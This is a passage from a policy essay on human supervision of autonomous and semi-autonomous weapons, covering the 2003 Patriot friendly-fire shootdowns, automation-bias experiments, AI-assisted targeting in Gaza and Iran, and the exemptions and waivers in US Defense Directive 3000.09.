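After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries then ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

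The standby rule was meant to give people more control, but it also turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An officer who believes the shot needs another decision has no reason to use the override.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed at least eight. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The board found that the Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

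People were also unreliable without the automation. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site. Both Patriot shootdowns happened in the kind of structured airspace where Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a briefing on the shootdowns, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills, which crews could pass without having to doubt what the screen showed.

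Boredom made this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, and after the war an investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley concluded that an automatic weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

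The investigations disagreed about how much blame the crews deserved. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the battery had shot down the Tornado in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The British inquiry listed the rules of engagement, the computer's criteria and the crew's training among the causes. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order to fire, arguing that he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. The officer looks like a moral crumple zone, though he did order the launch.

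The public waited more than 20 months for the report on the F/A-18 because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of its findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when Patriot crews lost the authority to fire without specific permission from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley considered the Patriots out of the fight from then on. They launched no more interceptors in that campaign, but there were also no more Iraqi missiles for them to stop, so the campaign didn't show whether the rule would have let one through.

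The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. The Army added checks to the firing process, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the computer's classification of a track. It also tried out a new command post, because a two-person crew in a van no longer seemed enough to run an engagement.

The results were mixed. Hawley reported in 2007 that errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested upgraded software. In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. This evidence comes from one observer and concerns one weapon, but he helped run the Army's own study of the problem and had little reason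 to exaggerate it.

### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdowns suggest automation bias, but two accidents can't show how common it is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

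How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a bit about AI trust it too much, while experts are better at judging when to rely on it.

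Some participants may have switched answers simply because they were guessing. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected by chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and switching shows bias only if they trust the advice more than it deserves. The study is better evidence that background changes how people use AI than of how often a trained operator would accept a wrong target.

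For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public group about 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model.

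This helps the case for supervised weapons. The cadets also behaved roughly as sensible supervisors should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean they wrongly distrusted the AI far more often than they wrongly trusted it. This figure is doubtful because the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, leaving nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they counted 516. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds, with an AI adviser in four of every nine rounds, would produce only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind.

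Too little trust in an automated system can kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The crew's ability to override the system did not protect the passengers.

Neither experiment tested a supervisor's whole job. The software showed participants every aircraft and asked for an answer, so the results measure whether people recognised a mistake, not whether they looked in time. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because nothing prompts them, and this is how a supervisor on the loop is most likely to fail. They also tested students earning a little course credit, not operators at the end of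 a long shift.

Earlier research they cite found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If this applies to weapons, improving the robot will make its supervisor worse at catching the few mistakes it still makes. The improvement may still reduce wrongful attacks overall, but the army should not estimate their rate by multiplying the robot's new error rate by the supervisor's old rate of missing errors.

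### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known dispute about hurried human approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to search large databases for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also reported that the army relied on it after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

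The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the early accounts of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders chose to require. They make this point in a footnote to a paper on another subject, and it does not settle what individual officers did.

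The two accounts blame different people, but a misidentified man might fare no better under one than the other, even though a human reviews the targets in both. Suppose a list of 100 names contains ten mistakes. An officer who checks only the target's sex will catch any women among the ten and approve all the men. An officer who spends an hour on each name but applies a standard that accepts weak evidence may approve many of the same men. The fault lies with the check in the first case and with the commander who set the standard in the second.

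### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

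AI appears to have contributed to the strike, but how much is uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US targeting software, had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all played a part. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. The officials listed AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

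David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may still not have had a fair chance to notice the mistake. A school does not move, so a lack of time like the Patriot crews faced is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the satellite images were out of date, an officer could have carefully compared Maven's recommendation with them and found that they matched. Ramos had the same problem in Afghanistan, where every source he had pointed to the wrong place. An extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to find newer information.

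The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had published no results by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the officer who approved the target ignored a warning, saw none, or hardly looked.

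Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new software could catch mistakes if it draws on information that the old process lacked, such as recent images or a current list of schools. If both programs use the same old file, they will repeat its mistakes, and the matching results will give the officer more reason to trust them. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

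### When the link goes dead

A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said the Minab school strike exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. The war in Ukraine has also shown how an army can lose human supervision of its weapons altogether. Both sides attack with small drones that operators steer by video feed, and both jam the radio links that carry the video. The signal also tends to fail when a drone drops behind trees or buildings, often in the last seconds before it strikes.

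Both armies have tried two main remedies. Some drones unreel a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but it can snag or break and it limits the drone's range. Others carry software that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres once the operator has locked onto a target. A person has still selected the target, so there is a human in the loop, as with the Javelin. But if the link fails and the soldiers in the target vehicle then climb out with their hands up, nobody can call the drone off.

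If a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, losing the link reduces the last number in the worked example to zero, which makes the whole product zero. Even if the supervisor is watching closely and has recognised the mistake, the command will not arrive. The outcome then depends on whether the designers programmed the weapon to break off, continue to a target that a person has already chosen, or look for a new one. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 ruled out the third option for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles.

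Breaking off the attack is the safest choice for bystanders, but it gives the enemy an easy defence, since a jammer would then turn away every drone in range. An army that is losing vehicles to enemy drones, and its own drones to jammers, will be tempted to let its drones carry on when jammed. The depot is an easier case, because a buried cable can connect the robot to its supervisor, and the robot can hold fire whenever the signal stops. Raiders could still disarm the robot by finding and cutting the cable, so the army would need a guard who could respond if they did.

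### Better screens, longer training and tighter limits

Defenders of supervised weapons can reply that most of these failures came from bad design and poor preparation, which an army can correct. Some evidence supports this, more strongly for some remedies than for others.

Much of the research on interfaces recommends making people think before they agree. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs get users to critically assess the machine's output and check it independently. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. They suggest adding deliberate friction, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating them before their attention fades. These remedies draw on decades of research into automation, but the researchers write about AI agents in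 general, not weapons, and do not test whether the remedies work together.

Friction also takes time, which a missile crew lacks. If an extra confirmation lengthened each check in the worked example from 10 seconds to 15, the supervisor could finish two checks instead of four. Even if the supervisor then recognised every mistake, the chance of saving the aircraft would fall from 0.126 to 0.09 (0.1 × 1 × 0.9). Friction is much better suited to a planned strike on a building than to the defence of a ship under attack.

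A screen that showed the supervisor where to look first would help the ship more. If the software listed the four most doubtful tracks at the top, and the friendly aircraft was among them 80 per cent of the time, the chance of saving it would rise to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about one half. But this works only if the software can identify the tracks it is likely to have wrong. The Tornado met all the Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a list based on those criteria might have put it near the bottom.

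The case for training rests mainly on the encouraging West Point results, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. More of them had studied science or engineering, they did better in the practice rounds, and they took the test three years later, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues controlled for some of these differences but acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. To find out, an army could train a randomly chosen half of a group of operators, then test the whole group on the weapon they will use.

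Hawley wants operators to practise on hard cases until they learn when to trust the system, and to stay in the job long enough to become experts. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people manage dangerous systems reliably for years, partly because they habitually expect things to go wrong. He did not think Patriot units had reached that standard by 2017, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

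Limits on area, time and targets are the most promising of the three remedies because they do not depend on anyone's alertness. No experiment has measured how much they help a supervisor, but the Tornado inquiry offers some evidence. It found that the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that the Army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. It also found that the planners of the Tornado's route home had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. With narrower criteria or a different route, the Patriot crew might never have had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

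An enemy who learns about such limits can exploit them, for example by sending a missile down a safe corridor. At the depot, though, the commander's limits on area, hours and targets could keep the supervisor's job manageable.

An army that wants to rely on a supervisor can measure the three chances separately before it fields the weapon. At the depot, it could stage night intrusions, with a few actors playing mechanics or intruders who surrender, and record whether the supervisor looked, what they recognised and when the stop command reached the gun. The people being tested should not know what is coming. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley saw Patriot crews repeat the old mistakes when tests departed from the script.

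## Can a weapons review bind the government that wrote it?

Staged night intrusions at the depot would show an army how often its supervisor catches a mistake, but someone has to make the army run these tests and act on the results. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 is meant to do this, and it requires realistic tests of the weapons it covers. Some of these weapons also need a senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before development and again before soldiers use it. The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, signed both versions of the directive. Whoever holds that office can waive the senior review or sign a new version that drops it.

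### Which weapons need senior review

Under the current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits one of these exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously (strictly, these are not autonomous weapons at all);
- supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against fast or massed attacks, if they select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
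- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other unmanned vehicles, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The automatic modes of the Phalanx and the Patriot fit the exemption for bases and ships. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review. Under the directive, the Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, but no one outside the service that wants the weapon has to check the reasoning. If the service asks, the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons will advise on whether a weapon needs senior review.

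Unlike Article 36, the treaty rule on weapons reviews, the directive has a test for when a software update makes a weapon count as new. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the enemy's likely countermeasures, take it outside what the officials approved. An ordinary weapon that engineers modify to select its own targets also needs review.

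The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA or the police, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it also does not cover early research, such as laboratory work and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

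### What the officials must verify

Three officials must approve at each stage, so a refusal by any one of them blocks the weapon. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, is one of the three at both stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
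| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the controls, tactics and training have shown it |
| Time and area | The weapon will attack within the intended limits, or else break off or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design keeps them to a minimum | Safeguards exist, and someone will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
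| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Officials consider the risk to bystanders as a separate item only at the first stage, when they have a design but no test results. Before fielding, they have to judge that risk from the general tests and the legal review.

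The list sets no thresholds for passing either. The directive's glossary defines keeping failures to a minimum as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This differs from the lowest possible risk, which could be achieved by never firing the weapon. The three officials decide what is acceptable.

### Three ways to get the depot robot approved

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the depot robot. The robot selects armed intruders and fires on them while a supervisor watches, so it is a supervised autonomous weapon. No exemption covers it, because it targets people.

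Under the ordinary process, the Army submits the design for review before formal development. The under secretary for research and engineering asks how the robot will tell a raider from a mechanic, and the Army adds staged surrenders to its test plan. Two years later, the Army asks for permission to field the robot. In the trials, the robot would have shot one of the 40 actors who surrendered. The under secretary for policy considers that unacceptable and refuses. The other two officials are satisfied, but one refusal is enough to stop the Army from fielding the robot.

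The Army could use an exemption to avoid senior review by limiting the robot's targets to drones and vehicles that rush the depot. Those targets are materiel, soldiers work at the depot, and a lorry speeding toward the gate is plausibly the kind of fast attack the exemption covers. But the lorry has a driver, and Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, made the same point to Breaking Defense about enemy tanks, which usually have people inside. A mechanic who drives up too fast in a pickup could die even though the robot officially selected only the vehicle.

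Suppose raiders attack the depot and the Army wants the original robot at the fence within a week. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Army cannot request the waiver itself, but the vice chairman or any one of the three under secretaries can. The vice chairman could therefore request it after the under secretary for policy had refused approval. The directive does not define urgent military need, and it does not require written reasons, an end date or a proper review once the emergency is over.

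The waiver covers only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the robot and examine its legality under other parts of the directive. The 2012 version said expressly that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped those words but still orders the services to carry out that review. With a waiver, though, nobody outside the Army has to agree that an error rate of one surrendering man in 40 is acceptable.

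### Whether any weapon has been through it

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review. This could mean that every weapon proposed by then was semi-autonomous, exempt or still an experiment, or that a deputy secretary had waived the review for some of them. The first explanation is plausible, since even the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Lawfare, said more cautiously that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the process.

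The Pentagon has since stopped answering the question. In January 2023, it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had been, were or would be subject to review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

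If the answer were still "none", officials could repeat what they said in 2019. Their silence may mean that some weapon has entered the process, but it may also reflect a general rule against discussing weapons in development. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". That fairly describes the written requirements, but outsiders cannot tell whether any review has met that description, because the Pentagon has not published one.

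### Whom the directive binds

The directive binds most people in the Pentagon. The head of a service cannot waive the senior review, and a commander in the field needs approval to switch an exempt weapon to a use that requires review. This is a real restraint because the people who most want a new weapon quickly often cannot exempt themselves from the rules.

A rule can also bind the person who made it, up to a point. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which forced President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, the Supreme Court considered a regulation that gave a special prosecutor independence from the president. The attorney general could have revoked the regulation but had not, and the Court held that the executive branch had to obey it while it remained in force. That regulation was published and had the force of law, and the prosecutor was relying on it in court. A court is much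 less likely to enforce Directive 3000.09 for an outsider, because it is internal policy. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 goes further, with a clause stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely put this clause in their orders, but it means the mechanic's family could not sue on the ground that an official had ignored the memorandum.

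In practice, the rule therefore limits the deputy secretary, the secretary and the president only by making them go to the trouble of changing it before they break it. A waiver is the quickest way to do that and leaves fewer traces than the others, though no deputy secretary's waiver appears to be on the public record.

### Wider exemptions and narrower definitions

The 2023 revision kept the main rule but widened the exemptions. It added an exemption for defending unmanned vehicles, as well as wording that lets a supervised weapon protect a base remotely through a network. Horowitz told reporters the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Kallenborn disagreed, arguing that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He said a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and use it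 if the dog wandered near a formation of enemy tanks.

Breaking Defense reads the network exemption as allowing a weapon to keep firing after the network fails, even though its remote supervisor can no longer see or stop it. The directive can also be read more strictly. It defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an attack even if the system fails, and its glossary lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Arguably, then, a gun that keeps firing after losing its connection is not supervised and does not qualify for the exemption. However, the service that wants the gun would be the first to decide which reading is right, and outsiders might never hear of the decision.

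The 2023 revision also dropped the 2012 sentence that prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, because a weapon that chose new targets would no longer meet the definition of semi-autonomous. Still, an engineer could follow the old sentence without interpreting a definition.

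Officials can also avoid senior review without using the exemptions, by reclassifying the weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to attack only targets they have selected, and Tan points out that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The drone needs no senior review when used that way, even if it could choose its own targets under other settings and orders.

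A commander who changed those orders without approval would break the directive. The Pentagon has more freedom because it interprets its own definitions. If it decided that Tan's scattered tanks still belonged to the "specific target group" that the brigade had selected, a swarm hunting for them one by one would still count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon would not have to waive or amend the directive.

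### The rewrite due in September 2026

The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel each of its directives every ten years, so the first version of Directive 3000.09 was due for renewal in 2022. The second version has had less time, because the June memorandum ordered an update by 3 September 2026. CSIS notes that the yearly reviews after that update give the directive its first fixed revision cycle.

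No updated directive had become public by early December, so its changes are unknown. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. The milestones in the article include guidance to the armed forces and the choice of a commander, but no new weapons directive. The Pentagon may have missed the September deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, although the law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change. The 2023 directive applies until a new version takes effect.

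The memorandum requires the update to be consistent with a policy that calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can control. An official could cite the first goal to argue that senior review is an unnecessary barrier, or the other two to argue for keeping it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, and that allies might then stop US forces from using their bases or airspace. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and requested answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego that month.

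Horowitz is less worried. In one of the paired essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he wrote that an update was already expected and made sense given how fast the technology was changing. He thought the Pentagon could use it to make the directive easier for the public to understand, but that everything depended on what the update said. The new command gives the Pentagon another ordinary reason to revise the directive. The current text requires the heads of the military services, the special operations commander and the directors of defence agencies to submit weapons for review, but doesn't mention a command with the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants for the new one.

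### Changing the review by memo

Hegseth has also changed how reviewers work without amending the directive. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told the officials who review and approve requests for counter-drone weapons and equipment to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

Hegseth replaced that memo within six weeks. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the new version, dated 5 November, requires senior officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of the counter-drone effort. The new version also omits a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". Finished legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through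 the task force's own legal adviser.

These memos leave the senior review in place, and many of the weapons concerned would be exempt from it anyway because they shoot at drones in defence of bases. Removing the line may only reflect a change in who does which job, so it does not show that the fielding review has gone. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the edit. The new reporting rule matters more. A reviewer who says no now creates a record of having caused a risk, but the memo, as reported, requires no matching record from a reviewer who approves a weapon that later shoots the wrong thing. People do die because of slow approvals when drones are attacking a base, so it is reasonable to count them. But reviewers who have to report only the risks of saying no will tend to approve weapons they should have rejected.

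### What one president can cancel

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), titled *National Security Memorandum on AI* in one public archive, in October 2024. It told national security agencies how to use AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. Less than two years later, the June 2026 memorandum cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence.

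The cancellation of NSM-25, which was not a weapons review, left Directive 3000.09 in force. But a framework published with the memorandum listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid, including removing the human in the loop from nuclear decisions. That framework appears to have been part of the guidance that Trump cancelled. The Pentagon had separately stated the same nuclear rule in 2022, so the rule did not depend on the framework alone.

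The new memorandum also changes who tests the software. Nguyen explains that the Biden approach sent the most advanced AI models to a civilian standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. The memorandum moves testing into the national security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts. A test that a supplier cannot refuse is stronger than a voluntary one, and military testers can use secret data and realistic missions. But they work for the organisation that wants to use the model, which can weaken the testing, as it did at the Navy's torpedo bureau.

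Limits on whom US forces may attack have proved equally easy to remove. According to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, Hegseth signed a directive in early 2025 that loosened Biden-era constraints on airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target. The earlier rules had limited human decisions more than machines, but an official can change an autonomous weapon's target list in the same way, without a new test of whether the weapon can recognise the people on it.

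### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The June memorandum also announced a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within the same 90 days. There is no public information on whether the annex exists yet or mentions weapons. Governments have good reasons to keep some rules secret, since an enemy who knew exactly when a robot must hold fire could exploit the limit.

Secrecy makes every other change harder to notice. Outsiders know that the exemptions grew between the 2012 and 2023 directives because the Pentagon published both, which let Human Rights Watch compare them line by line. If a secret annex allowed something that the public directive appeared to forbid, critics would keep quoting the directive, and officials who knew about the annex could not correct them. The public would then learn little from even an honest statement that the Pentagon "follows its policy",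 because nobody outside would know which policy it meant.

### Fewer people to do the reviewing

A government can keep a weapons review in its rules while removing the people who carry it out. When a deputy secretary waives senior review, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation matters more, because its scrutiny of weapons' trials is one of the remaining safeguards.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Congress decides the final amount, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would give the office more autonomous weapons to test.

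Civilian-harm staff help commanders avoid killing bystanders and learn from cases where they did. In early 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which does much of this work, but those reports do not establish how many people left. A statute requires the department to have the centre, so Hegseth could reduce its staff but could not lawfully abolish it. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review of the Minab school strike later listed staff cuts among the causes, though it is not clear that they meant these posts.

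CBS News reported that Hegseth also fired several of the military's top lawyers in February 2025. Their offices still carry out legal reviews of new weapons, but a lawyer asked to approve the depot robot now knows that the secretary is willing to fire senior lawyers.

### What the defenders can say

Supporters of the Pentagon's approach have good answers to some of these criticisms. Rules about autonomy go out of date quickly, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy in this field may be obsolete within six months. If the 2012 directive had been impossible to change, it would also have kept its faults. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one. The 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and the working group. Programme managers have less reason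 to avoid the process if they know what to submit and to whom.

A deputy secretary can also narrow an exemption as quickly as widen it, but the pressure to widen it is stronger. During a war, commanders will ask for exemptions every week, while the people who would benefit from stricter rules are mostly foreigners who don't know the directive exists.

The June memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum's call for updated policies and more technical talent. Horowitz thinks its language on accountability would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously, and sees more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change.

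The White House memorandum defines controllability as being able to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". An army would arguably meet that standard if it studied the depot robot's log and corrected the software after the robot had shot the mechanic. The standard is weaker than the directive's requirement for supervised weapons, which must let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the updated directive replaced its definition with the memorandum's, supervisors could lose the requirement that gives them a chance to stop an attack in time.

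The best argument for the waiver is that it makes clear who decided. In a senior review, three officials share the decision, and each can blame the other two. A waiver needs the approval of the deputy secretary, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. If the depot robot goes to the fence under a waiver and kills the mechanic, investigators will know who let the Army skip the review. That official had far more control over the outcome than the soldier at the console, so it is better to hold the official responsible than to make the soldier a moral crumple zone.

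But the deputy secretary answers first to the secretary and the president, who may have wanted the robot at the fence as much as the Army did. Others can question the waiver only if they learn of it. The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone, but a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year now requires notice to Congress. Even then, the deputy secretary can say the need was urgent, and nobody can use the directive's text to disprove this because it never defines "urgent military need".

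## Can a legislature make the review binding?

Congress can require the Pentagon to report a waiver, or it can forbid the Army to field a weapon that has not passed the review. If the law only requires notice, the deputy secretary can still waive the senior review, and the Army can put the depot robot at the fence that afternoon. Members of Congress find out about the waiver within a month, so if the robot kills the mechanic on the tenth day, they may hear of the death first. A ban keeps the robot out of service until it passes the review, and an official who deploys it anyway breaks the law as well as departmental policy.

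So far Congress has required only that it be notified of waivers. An official who must explain a waiver in writing to the people who control the Pentagon's budget may hesitate to sign it, but the decision still belongs to the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon must report

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and since the 2024 act it has used these acts to learn more about Directive 3000.09. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe how each act built on the one before.

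| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive | Within 30 days of the change | What changed and why |
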